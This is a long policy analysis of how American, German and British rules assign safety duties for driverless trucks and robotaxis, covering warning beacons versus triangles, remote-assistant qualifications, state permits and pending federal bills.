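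Many blind people have a further reason to oppose the rule for robotaxis, because an operator might refuse to carry their guide dogs. They have long complained of such refusals by ride-hail drivers, and in September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber over its treatment of disabled passengers. A robotaxi without an operator has no one on board to refuse the dog. Requiring an operator would also raise the fare.

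Passengers who use wheelchairs may want someone in the vehicle, since many need help fastening the chair to the floor. But that person doesn't need a driver's license or to sit in the driver's seat. An ordinance like Minneapolis's would require a paid person at the wheel but might not require that person to get out and help.

Not all safety groups favor keeping a person in the cab. Some have supported changing the federal rule on warning triangles, which requires drivers to step out into traffic to place them.

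### How warning triangles required a person

A long-standing federal trucking rule, 49 CFR 392.22, applies when a truck stops on the road or shoulder for any reason other than traffic. The driver must switch on the hazard flashers and put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, as soon as possible and within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the driver places them about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck, with different spacing near a curve or the crest of a hill. A related rule, 393.25(e), requires a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily, which ruled out most flashing alternatives to the triangles.

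An ADS cannot place warning triangles on the shoulder, and these rules were not written with automation in mind. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the triangle rule a de facto ban on autonomous trucking. That is a slight exaggeration, because Aurora began its driverless service five months before it had permission to operate without triangles. For most of that time, however, it had an observer aboard who could presumably have put them out.

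Without an observer, a company would need crews along the route. A crew driving at 60 mph covers 10 miles in ten minutes, so the company would need one at least every 20 miles, or about 30 between Fort Worth and El Paso. Even that spacing leaves no time for the crew to reach its vehicle or turn around at an exit.

Aurora and Waymo asked FMCSA for an exemption that would let them and similar companies use amber lights mounted high on the cab, flashing forward and backward. The agency published the request in March 2023 and received 51 comments. Twenty-five supported it, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral.

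The supporters included truck makers, developers, the American Trucking Associations, the National Fraternal Order of Police and the Institute for Safer Trucking, which was worried about the danger to drivers who put out triangles in bad weather or poor light. Opponents included the Transport Workers Union, the Amalgamated Transit Union, the Truck Safety Coalition and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA). Critics feared that a trailer or a bend in the road could hide the lights. The Amalgamated Transit Union also asked what would happen if the truck was on its side or had lost power.

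### Why FMCSA refused in 2024

In December 2024, FMCSA turned the companies down because it thought they had not met the legal requirement to show that beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles (*Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2024). The companies had asked to use any arrangement of lights "of similar effectiveness", without specifying the number or exact position. They also wanted the permission to cover every operator of such trucks in the country, including companies that did not yet exist.

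In one of the two studies used as evidence, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, working for Waymo, had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track, half by day and half by night. The institute reported that participants preferred the beacons, but FMCSA noted that eight out of ten of those who answered chose triangles when asked which device was better at signaling a stopped truck. Just after a curve, in daylight, nine of 12 drivers noticed the truck with beacons and all 12 noticed the one with triangles.

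FMCSA called the beacons' performance at the curve "significantly worse", but the numbers are too small to establish that. If both devices worked equally well, there would still be about an 11% chance that all three misses would fall among the drivers who saw beacons. The result is a reason for more testing at curves, where a light fixed to the cab is most likely to be hidden.

Aurora's study was larger and more realistic. Sensors on a truck parked beside Interstate 45 in Texas recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. Overall, slightly more of them responded to beacons than to triangles, but triangles did better in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total.

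Neither study included a truck with no warning device. Drivers may have slowed or moved over because they saw a large truck on the shoulder. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about either device. People also appear to have stopped the trucks and switched on the lights, so the studies didn't show that an ADS would reliably do both after a fault.

FMCSA also pointed out that a beacon on the cab has to be visible from farther away than a triangle to give the same warning. The farthest triangle is 200 feet behind the trailer, and the cab is roughly 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear. An approaching driver would therefore have to see the beacon from about 260 feet farther away, a distance covered in 2.7 seconds at 65 mph. For a driver coming around a bend, that could determine whether there is room to change lanes.

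The companies replied that their lights would come on immediately, while it can take ten minutes for someone to put out triangles. This is a strong point, since the truck's flashers are the only warning behind it until somebody walks back with the triangles.

FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* called the decision a win for safety and labor advocates. By then only Aurora needed the exemption, because Waymo had left trucking in July 2023.

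### From lawsuit to exemption

Aurora sued in 2025, arguing that the refusal would hold back driverless trucking "for no valid or lawful reason", according to OOIDA's magazine, Land Line. No court decided the question. On October 9, 2025, during a government shutdown, FMCSA granted Aurora a temporary waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*.

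The waiver lasted three months. FMCSA (2026) granted another in April 2026, and a further one ran from July 10 to October 9. Other companies could use the waiver if they notified the agency, and Kodiak did.

Meanwhile, Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) sets out the company's evidence from the first waiver. Between October 10, 2025 and January 9, 2026, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no beacon faults and no collisions while a truck was stopped with its beacons on. It had 109 heavy trucks when it applied and expected the fleet to grow to thousands over the five years.

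Ten hours without a collision is too little data to show which device is safer. Even if other vehicles hit stopped trucks once every three hours and 20 minutes on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in that time, and the real rate is surely far lower with either device. The data are better evidence that the lights switch on and stay on, though many of the trucks must have had people aboard, since Aurora had driven only about 250,000 driverless miles in total by early 2026.

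As evidence of how the beacons affect other drivers, Aurora resubmitted the two studies from 2022 that FMCSA had found insufficient. It also argued that wind can knock warning triangles over or blow them away, and suggested that the agency consider allowing beacons on ordinary trucks too.

OOIDA formally opposed the application. It argued that regulators should not approve driverless trucks until the technology was perfected, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). No safety device, including a warning triangle, meets that standard. The association also made a narrower objection, similar to one FMCSA raised in 2024, that the evidence didn't cover enough weather, light, traffic and road conditions.

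FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, reported that it runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031 and that the agency's notice is Federal Register document 2026-20734. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reported that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the exemption while OOIDA questioned its safety.

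The conditions address several of the objections from 2024. The beacons must be at designated points on the cab, meet set brightness levels and have a backup power supply. They must come on within five minutes, half the time allowed for triangles, and the hazard flashers must also stay on. Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were or should have been on. The exemption doesn't cover trucks carrying passengers or hazardous materials. Any company with equivalent Level 4 trucks can use the exemption after notifying FMCSA in writing and showing that it meets the conditions.

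FMCSA concluded from these controls and Aurora's studies and test data that beacons were at least as safe as triangles. It also valued not requiring anyone to walk into traffic. The controls make the beacons more reliable and easier to monitor, but they don't provide the missing comparison with an unmarked truck or put a light closer to a driver coming around a bend. The crash reports may eventually settle the question if enough trucks stop in difficult locations.

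The triangle rule required a person only to set out warning triangles, and beacons can now warn traffic instead. Beacons can't change a tire, check a load or tell firefighters what is burning. Someone still has to come to the truck for those tasks, but usually not within ten minutes.

### Choices in writing a rule

AB 316 required an operator who was *able* to monitor the truck and take over. Ability is easy to check from a license and a training record, but the Tempe operator had both. A rule meant to catch failures would also have to make the operator watch the road, through short shifts and a camera that somebody checks. Requiring the person to sit in the driver's seat, as the Colorado and Minneapolis proposals did, at least rules out sleeping in the berth. An observer like Aurora's could satisfy a proposal that required only "a person aboard."

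The vehicles a rule covers should also depend on what the person onboard is there to do. A threshold of 10,001 pounds covers many box trucks as well as tractor-trailers eight times as heavy, which makes sense only if the danger begins well below the size of an interstate truck. AB 33 covers vehicles based on where their goods are going, which has little to do with how hard a truck hits but a good deal to do with delivery jobs. The House bill's onboard rule, for vehicles mainly carrying children or hazardous materials, fits roadside work better, because children and dangerous cargo may need attention as soon as the vehicle stops.

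A permanent rule would keep the operator even if driverless trucks proved far safer than ordinary ones. A rule that expires on a fixed date may end before there is enough evidence to judge their safety. AB 316 avoided an automatic expiry by providing for a review after at least five years, but the legislature would still have had to judge driverless trucks using evidence from a state where every truck had an operator, and a supervised truck's crash record doesn't show how often it would have crashed without one.

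Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring developers to simulate what each truck would have done if the operator had not intervened, as Waymo did for its early cars, and to publish the results. They could also lift the requirement in stages, starting with a few trucks on one route in good weather, or use evidence from states that already allow trucks with no one aboard, such as Texas.

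## American rules for driverless operation and remote staff

No federal rule requires a person aboard a Level 4 vehicle simply because it drives itself, and none specifies what a developer must show before removing that person. States decide both matters, and California's rules differ greatly from those in Texas.

### Who regulates what

NHTSA regulates vehicles by writing the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and by overseeing recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, so NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. The standards don't include a test of how well an ADS drives.

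FMCSA regulates the companies and drivers that run commercial vehicles across state lines. Its rules cover medical fitness, drug testing, working hours and vehicle inspections. These rules usually don't apply to robotaxis, because a vehicle generally counts as commercial only if it weighs at least 10,001 pounds, is built to carry more than eight people for pay, or needs warning signs for hazardous cargo.

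States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether a vehicle may run with no one on board. They can't set their own standard for a part that NHTSA already regulates, such as the brakes, but who has to be in the vehicle looks more like a licensing question. Cities have the least power. Texas bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles, and in California state agencies issue the permits, even though the cars have caused problems in San Francisco. A city can pass an ordinance like the one in Minneapolis only where state law allows it.

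### California's route to an empty cab

The regulations that California adopted on April 28, 2026 cover testing in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and commercial service in its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A developer that wants to run without a driver must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to deploy.

| Stage | Cars and other light vehicles | Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more |
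|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles, at least 100,000 in California |
| Testing without one | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles, at least 100,000 in California |
| Commercial service | After both stages | After both stages |

A truck developer therefore needs a million test miles, but up to 800,000 of them can come from other states if the developer reports them as California requires. Twenty supervised trucks, each driving the average 85,991 miles a year, would finish the first stage in about three and a half months. Shuttles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per stage.

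These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver. At the injury-crash rates given earlier for human drivers, a fleet of either cars or trucks would have about a 70% chance of finishing both stages without an injury crash. They can still reveal a system that is much more dangerous than human drivers. Cruise's driverless cars had about 60 crashes of all kinds per million miles, or about three in 50,000 miles, compared with fewer than one for Uber's human drivers over the same distance.

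The decision therefore depends largely on the safety case. The developer has to describe its evidence on hardware failures, software behavior, cybersecurity and daily operations, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. For driverless vehicles, the developer also has to explain what triggers a request for help from remote staff, how quickly they respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delay on their link to the vehicle. The DMV approves deployment if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a standard that leaves the agency a good deal of discretion.

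During the first stage, the safety driver sits in the driver's seat and must be able to take over immediately. The driver needs a nearly clean driving record and training in recovering from hazardous situations, and truck drivers must follow hours-of-service rules. The sections on these drivers do not require a camera to check where they are looking, although Uber's experience in Tempe suggests that such a camera would improve safety more than requiring a clean record.

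### Who may work remotely

California sets separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Both sets apply in testing and in commercial service.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| License | Right class for the vehicle, held for three years | Any valid driver's license |
| Driving record | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drunk or drugged driving in ten | No requirement |
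| Working hours | Hours-of-service rules, for trucks | No limit |
| Drug and alcohol testing | Yes, for trucks | No |
| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |

A remote driver in California must meet most of the standards for a driver in the cab. Tesla's staff, who can drive a stuck robotaxi remotely, would need permits to do so there.

The rules for remote assistants are much lighter. They don't require an American license or a workplace in the United States, so Waymo could keep using its agents in the Philippines. An assistant for Aurora's trucks could also keep working 12-hour shifts. The rules set no ratio of assistants to vehicles, but a company has to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many people must be available.

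That flexibility suits remote assistance because a large fleet can have more cars per worker than a small one without making more requests wait. A single fixed ratio would require too many workers for the large fleet or allow too few for the small one. But the usefulness of a staffing description depends on how well the DMV reviews it, and a company can describe a sensible process that fails during a power cut.

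Training agents for each type of request is a sensible response to mistakes like the one in Austin, where an agent failed to recognize an active school bus, though it might not have prevented that mistake. The rules don't require a second agent to check an answer when a wrong one could send a car past children.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

In the San Francisco power cut, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. Under the new rules, a company with vehicles on public roads must staff an emergency line well enough to answer within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. This applies to both trucks and cars, but light vehicles must also have a two-way voice link that lets a firefighter beside the car reach someone within 30 seconds.

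The rules also require remote staff who answer a call to be able to keep the vehicle still, let an emergency official move it if it has an override, or make it move as the official directs. This is slower than waving to a driver, but much better than reaching a recorded message.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as a way to clear vehicles from active emergency zones. The regulation gives the company two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet but sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave. A car stuck behind another robotaxi might receive the order promptly but be unable to move. The two-minute duty appears only among the requirements for vehicles under 10,001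 pounds, so it does not apply to heavy trucks.

### The company in place of the driver

California's rules take the things a driver does and turn most of them into duties for the company:

| What a driver does | What the company must do instead |
|---|---|
| Catches a failure | Complete the test miles, present a safety case and show how the vehicle stops itself |
| Works out a confusing scene | Monitor a link with a backup network and provide trained remote staff |
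| Follows a detour | Have remote staff follow officials' directions and check that the truck may legally use the road |
| Talks to police and firefighters | Answer within 30 seconds and publish a plan for dealing with the vehicle |
| Goes through a truck inspection | Show that the truck can reach the inspection point and obey the officer |
| Gets a ticket | Receive a notice of noncompliance |

The approach differs most from an onboard requirement in the first row, where nobody has to watch the road. If the ADS fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and if it can't, the developer must have another way of bringing it to a controlled stop. This relies on engineering that the DMV can examine in advance, whereas a bored operator's attention is hard to examine. But it doesn't protect against a failure that neither the developer nor the DMV thought of.

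Remote staff may not choose a truck's detour using only an ordinary map application, which might send it under a low bridge. If the truck might be too tall or too heavy for the detour, it must park legally while someone checks. A truck may take a detour for safety, but not merely to deliver its load on time.

The permit requirements cover physical work at the roadside less fully. The company must explain who does what after a vehicle stops, and report monthly on vehicles that stopped in a traffic lane and needed someone to retrieve or drive them. The requirements set no deadline for a mechanic or tow truck to arrive, which looks like the most obvious gap after fireworks and floods stranded Waymo's cars in 2026.

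The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit when a company fails to meet these duties, as it did with Waymo's freeway service. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Otherwise it must give 15 days' notice for a testing permit and 30 days' for a deployment permit.

### The lighter approach in Texas

Texas has allowed vehicles with nobody aboard since 2017, and for years companies needed no special permit to run them. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies have needed authorization from the Texas DMV since May 28, 2026, to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver.

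To get authorization in Texas, a company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also give the authorities a plan telling police and firefighters how to contact a support worker and how to move or tow the vehicle. Texas sets no minimum test mileage and no separate qualifications for remote assistants. Its DMV can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

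| Question | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| What must a company show first? | Test results and a safety case, which the state reviews | Its own certification that the vehicles meet the requirements |
| How far must it test? | 50,000 or 500,000 miles per stage | No set distance |
| Who may advise a vehicle? | A licensed person with certified training | The company decides |
| How fast must it answer an emergency call? | Within 30 seconds | No set time |

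In Texas, the El Paso truck can start driverless work once its developer is confident and the state has accepted the paperwork, whereas in California it would first have to complete two stages of testing. Supporters of the Texas approach can point out that nobody has shown that a mileage threshold prevents crashes, and that evidence about driverless operation can come only from doing it. The weakness is that the company judges its own readiness, and the state steps in mainly after something has gone wrong.

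The two systems also depend on each other. California allows four-fifths of a truck's test miles to be driven elsewhere, and most driverless trucks are in Texas. People on other states' roads therefore bear much of the early risk from the testing that California will use to make its more cautious decision.

### FMCSA and remote workers

FMCSA considers a person who drives a truck remotely to be a driver. That person needs a commercial license and must meet the agency's rules on medical fitness, drug testing and working hours, just like a driver in the cab. Otherwise a company could avoid those rules by having its drivers work remotely.

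Hours-of-service rules are poorly suited to remote driving. A remote driver who spends five minutes with each of 12 stuck trucks has driven for only one hour, and could finish a long shift well short of the 11-hour driving limit. The 14-hour window would apply first, but it would still let someone drive after 13 hours of handling emergencies, when they may well be tired.

The agency has not settled how to regulate remote assistants. Its 2023 notice asked how far the rules on drivers' hours, drug tests and physical fitness should extend to people who give a truck guidance without driving it, and whether to limit how many trucks one assistant can be responsible for. The argument for regulating assistants is that bad guidance can put a truck somewhere dangerous. The argument against is that a person answering an occasional question does not need the strength to handle a fifth wheel, or necessarily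 the skill to reverse a trailer.

Cost is a weak objection to requiring higher qualifications for remote workers. A remote worker who costs $45 an hour and looks after 15 trucks adds five cents a mile. A license requirement that raised the hourly cost by 20% would add one more cent a mile, while halving the number of trucks per worker would add five.

FMCSA published an advance notice of a possible rule on automated trucks in May 2019. It later scheduled a formal proposal for May 2026 but missed that date. In September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new strategy for automated vehicles (Guthrie, 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*), but the strategy doesn't bind trucking companies. Until there is a rule, a remote assistant guiding trucks across several states works under each state's requirements, and Texas requires very little.

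The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), introduced in the House by Representative Vince Fong of California, would settle much of this in the industry's favor. It would allow Level 4 and 5 trucks to operate across state lines without a driver, either aboard or remote. Its stated purpose is to override state laws that require a human occupant. FMCSA would have until September 30, 2027 to make clear that rules written for human drivers, such as those on working hours and drug tests, don't apply to an ADS. The bill defines remote assistance as advice given in response to a particular event, but sets no qualifications for the person giving it.

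### The BUILD America 250 Act

The other main House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is more cautious. It is a highway and transit bill that would authorize $580 billion over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). Its provisions on automated commercial vehicles treat different vehicles and jobs separately instead of imposing a general requirement to keep a driver.

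The bill would require an onboard operator for trucks carrying enough hazardous material to need placards, the diamond-shaped warning signs on the outside of a vehicle. For many flammable or corrosive products, the threshold is 1,001 pounds. An operator who could not have prevented a crash can still tell firefighters what is leaking and keep bystanders away.

The bill's operator requirement would change less than it seems, because existing federal rules already require someone to attend a placarded truck on a public road or shoulder, with exceptions for necessary duties. For the most dangerous explosives, that person must be awake and either in the vehicle but not in the sleeper berth, or within 100 feet and able to see it. California, which allows other trucks to run with no one in the cab, goes further than the bill and excludes placarded loads from its automated vehicle program altogether,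 along with bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement.

A second onboard requirement covers vehicles that mainly carry children. Here too, the strongest reason for having a person on board is to handle what happens after the vehicle stops. Young children can't be relied on to leave a smoking bus in an orderly way or wait safely beside a highway. The best person to supervise them might be a trained attendant, who wouldn't need to be a skilled driver.

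The bill would require a driver in the driver's seat at Level 3, which follows from the definition of that level. This requirement would stop a company from calling its system Level 3 while letting the driver sleep, but it would add no restriction on Level 4 trucks.

The bill would also set qualification and working-hour rules for remote staff and require them to work in the United States. This would fill a gap in FMCSA's rules. The location rule would probably have little effect on the truck developers, since Aurora's assistants already work in Texas and Pennsylvania. Waymo has agents in the Philippines, but the rule would probably not cover them because a robotaxi is not normally a commercial motor vehicle under federal law.

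Delay is a weak reason for the location rule. Waymo's median delay is a tenth of a second longer when the worker is abroad, which hardly matters to a stopped vehicle. The rule is easier to defend as a way to ensure that investigators can question the worker and that American labor law applies. It would also protect American jobs, whether or not it improved safety.

The bill would set up a committee to advise on the oversight ratio. This is better than writing a number into law before companies have published how often their vehicles request help. The committee would be most useful if it had those figures and considered a maximum waiting time as an alternative to a maximum number of trucks.

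The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026, so the bill's compromise on automation had support in both parties. The bill then stalled, and in July the committee's chair, Sam Graves, said it would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress moved the September 30 deadline for renewing federal transportation programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

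By early November the full House had not voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Davis writes for Transportation for America, an advocacy group that wants the bill dropped. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat who introduced it with Graves and is likely to lead the committee from January, wants to use it as the starting point for negotiations in 2027. Davis expects as many as a third of the committee's seats to change, so the 62 to 2 vote may not predict how the new committee would vote.

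### Vehicles with nothing to take hold of

Federal vehicle policy is making it easier to remove manual controls, even as some lawmakers try to keep a person near them. Many safety standards were written for vehicles with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors. In 2022 NHTSA changed its crash-protection standards so they could apply to vehicles without a steering wheel. In 2025 it announced plans to revise others, including those for gear selectors and windshield wipers.

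A vehicle that doesn't meet a standard needs an exemption. In August 2025 NHTSA granted one to Zoox for demonstrations of its robotaxi, which has two facing benches and no steering wheel or pedals. For commercial sale or service, manufacturers usually seek a temporary exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer. That cap is low for a company as ambitious as Waymo, but Waymo avoids it by using cars with ordinary controls.

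Representative Bob Latta introduced a new version of the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles a year, require developers to prepare a safety case, and restrict what states can regulate. An earlier bill of the same name passed the House in 2017 but not the Senate. Like the BUILD America 250 Act, the new version will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

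In California, a vehicle without manual controls can get a deployment permit if it meets the federal standards or has an exemption from them. But the state's power to put a person back aboard is much less useful in such a vehicle. Its regulations define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat, and a driver's seat as a position, sitting or standing, from which a person can drive, so an attendant with a handheld controller could qualify. In a robotaxi with no driving controls of any kind, the DMV could require only "support personnel", who could reassure passengers, call for help and perhaps press a stop button if the manufacturer had fitted one.

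## How other countries assign responsibility to a person

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most of Europe, requires every vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets that requirement while an ADS is driving it, if the vehicle complies with national technical rules and the country has a law on how it may operate. Each country can therefore decide who, if anyone, takes the driver's place. Germany and Japan require a particular person to be on duty, Britain plans to license companies, and China's national guidance still calls for someone aboard most commercial vehicles.

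### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legalized Level 4 driving within approved areas in 2021 by amending its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Every such vehicle needs a technical supervisor, whom the act defines as a natural person able to deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers. The supervisor does not drive, and the vehicle must be able to drive without anyone watching it continuously. Passengers must also be able to deactivate the vehicle, which then brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

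Suppose the El Paso truck were driving in Germany and came up behind a broken-down van where a solid line forbade passing. Because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it would have to stop, propose a way around the van and send the supervisor data on the scene. The supervisor may approve the maneuver only if the data are good enough to judge it and the maneuver would not endanger traffic. If the ADS cannot handle a situation, the supervisor can specify a maneuver, which the truck still carries out on its own. The truck must not carry out any maneuver that would endanger people. Aurora's and Motional's remote staff work in much the same way, but in Germany the limits come from a statute instead of company policy.

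The act sets no response time in seconds. A supervisor must deactivate the ADS "unverzüglich" when it signals the need, and must contact the passengers just as promptly once the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. German law generally reads this as "without culpable delay", so a court would judge the response by the circumstances. The vehicle must signal early enough to give the supervisor time to respond, and must stop by itself if the data link drops. A developer therefore can't rely on the supervisor to catch a failure within seconds.

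The provisions on supervisors also don't limit how many vehicles one person may oversee. Instead, the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle) must show that someone can deactivate it and approve its maneuvers at all times. The authority that approves the operating area can attach conditions, so it could presumably set such a limit for a particular service.

German regulators can also obtain information that American companies refused to give Senator Markey. The keeper must record when and how often a supervisor approves a maneuver, the communication delay, and every command sent to the vehicle. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, can demand these records to check that the vehicle is operating safely, and may share non-personal data with researchers. The KBA could therefore work out how often a fleet needs help, even if the figure is never made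 public.

### An engineer on duty

The supervisor's qualifications appear in a separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They also need training from the vehicle's manufacturer, a driving license for that class of vehicle and no more than three penalty points.

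These requirements suit diagnosing faults better than interpreting traffic. A degree in electrical engineering would not have helped the agent in Austin recognize an active school bus. However, supervisors may delegate work to people with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these assistants at least once a year and test them on simulated breakdowns, and anyone who approves maneuvers needs the right driving license. One engineer could therefore be responsible for many assistants, which would make the qualification requirement much cheaper to meet.

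Once a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out why it stopped before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. That person may stand outside and use a remote control, but only within six metres of the vehicle and at walking pace. Driving any faster requires someone in a driver's seat. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road without delay, even if the supervisor has not yet found the cause.

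Germany allows an empty cab but in practice requires a crew that can reach it. Its rules come closer to covering roadside work than California's permit rules do, but neither set limits how long the crew may take to arrive.

Every day before service begins, the keeper must also have someone take the vehicle on a test drive and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tires and sensors. A full inspection is required every 90 days. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate and the test drive unnecessary, because the vehicles constantly diagnose themselves. The objection is reasonable for duplicated checks, but self-diagnosis only finds faults that the system can detect.

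The rules are stricter during testing. A developer must have a supervisor on site and constantly monitor the vehicle, though the KBA can grant exceptions to many of the requirements. To get an operating permit afterwards, the manufacturer needs test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than one driven by a person. This standard is more definite than California's "unreasonable risk", but fatal crashes are so rare that tests can hardly prove the vehicle causes fewer of them.

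Germany has little experience yet with how these rules work in regular service. As of April 27, 2026, no vehicle there had a Level 4 operating permit, though many cities had test projects, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The studies and industry statements the service reviewed attributed the slow start mainly to the lack of internationally harmonized rules, which makes it hard to sell the same vehicle abroad.

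### Who pays after a crash in Germany

In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for the harm it causes even if the keeper is not at fault, and generally remains liable when the automation fails. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the legislature doubled the limit on compensation for injuries to €10 million.

German law presumes that a driver was at fault for a crash unless the driver can show otherwise. No such presumption applies to a technical supervisor, who is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. This reduces the risk that the supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone" like the operator in Tempe, while the victim is still compensated.

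Insurers can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but they often struggle to prove a software fault without access to the data. A new EU product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in a technically complex system. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law.

### Germany's remote drivers

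A remote driver in Germany has a different legal position from a technical supervisor. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), in force since December 1, 2025, makes the remote driver the vehicle's legal driver while they are controlling it or should be. The usual presumption of fault therefore seems to apply to them.

Remote drivers must be physically in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time. They must be at least 21, work directly for the keeper, have held the right license for three years and meet the medical standards for carrying passengers. They must follow the rules on driving and rest times and may not transport dangerous goods. The authority can require a safety driver in the vehicle for an initial period.

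Germany also limits the delay. The time for the picture to reach the driver's screen and the time for a command to reach the vehicle's controls may add up to no more than 0.2 seconds. If the total is longer, the driver has to slow down to

*v′ = v × 0.2/L*

where *v* is the vehicle's speed when the delay passes the limit and *L* is the total delay in seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour (31 mph), the vehicle travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 kilometres per hour, so that the vehicle again covers 2.8 metres before a command takes effect. The experimental car in Luxembourg, with its delay of about 0.225 seconds, would have to slow from 50 to 44. Motional reports 0.38 seconds in total, which is fine for giving advice but would limit a remotely driven car to 26.

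The speed formula addresses the delay, but a remote driver's reaction usually takes much longer than the permitted delay. The screen must also show the estimated stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the driver's reaction and the delay. This may help more than the formula, since Vay's trainees in Las Vegas found it hard to judge braking from a picture.

A company may be able to combine the two German roles. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages say the ordinance lets a remote person take control of an autonomous vehicle. A technical supervisor could therefore look after the El Paso truck on the interstate and a remote driver could take it through the last few streets, provided the company has both kinds of approval.

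The remote-driving ordinance expires at the end of November 2030. Until then, keepers have to fund independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers, with a final report due three years after the vehicle's registration. The research could supply evidence about full working shifts, which short experiments with students can't provide.

### Britain's licensed operators

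To count as self-driving under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, meaning that its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A truck that needed an attentive operator to catch its failures would therefore not count as self-driving. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

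The act separates journeys with a "user-in-charge" from those without one. A user-in-charge sits where they could take control, and has to do so when the vehicle signals them to. While the vehicle is driving itself, they are generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but remain responsible for matters such as insurance. On other journeys, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The operator will normally be a company that employs people to do this work.

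The act leaves it to regulations and license conditions to settle where those people are located, how quickly they must respond and how many vehicles each may oversee. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, which meant the licensing rules would still be under development in late 2026. It also promised to introduce a separate permit scheme early, so that pilot taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver could start from spring 2026. Taxi-like services need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives British cities more influence than American ones usually have.

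Remote driving may end up with stricter limits. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended banning remote driving from abroad because the police could do little about an offender in another country. This reasoning applies less strongly to someone who advises a vehicle remotely but does not drive it.

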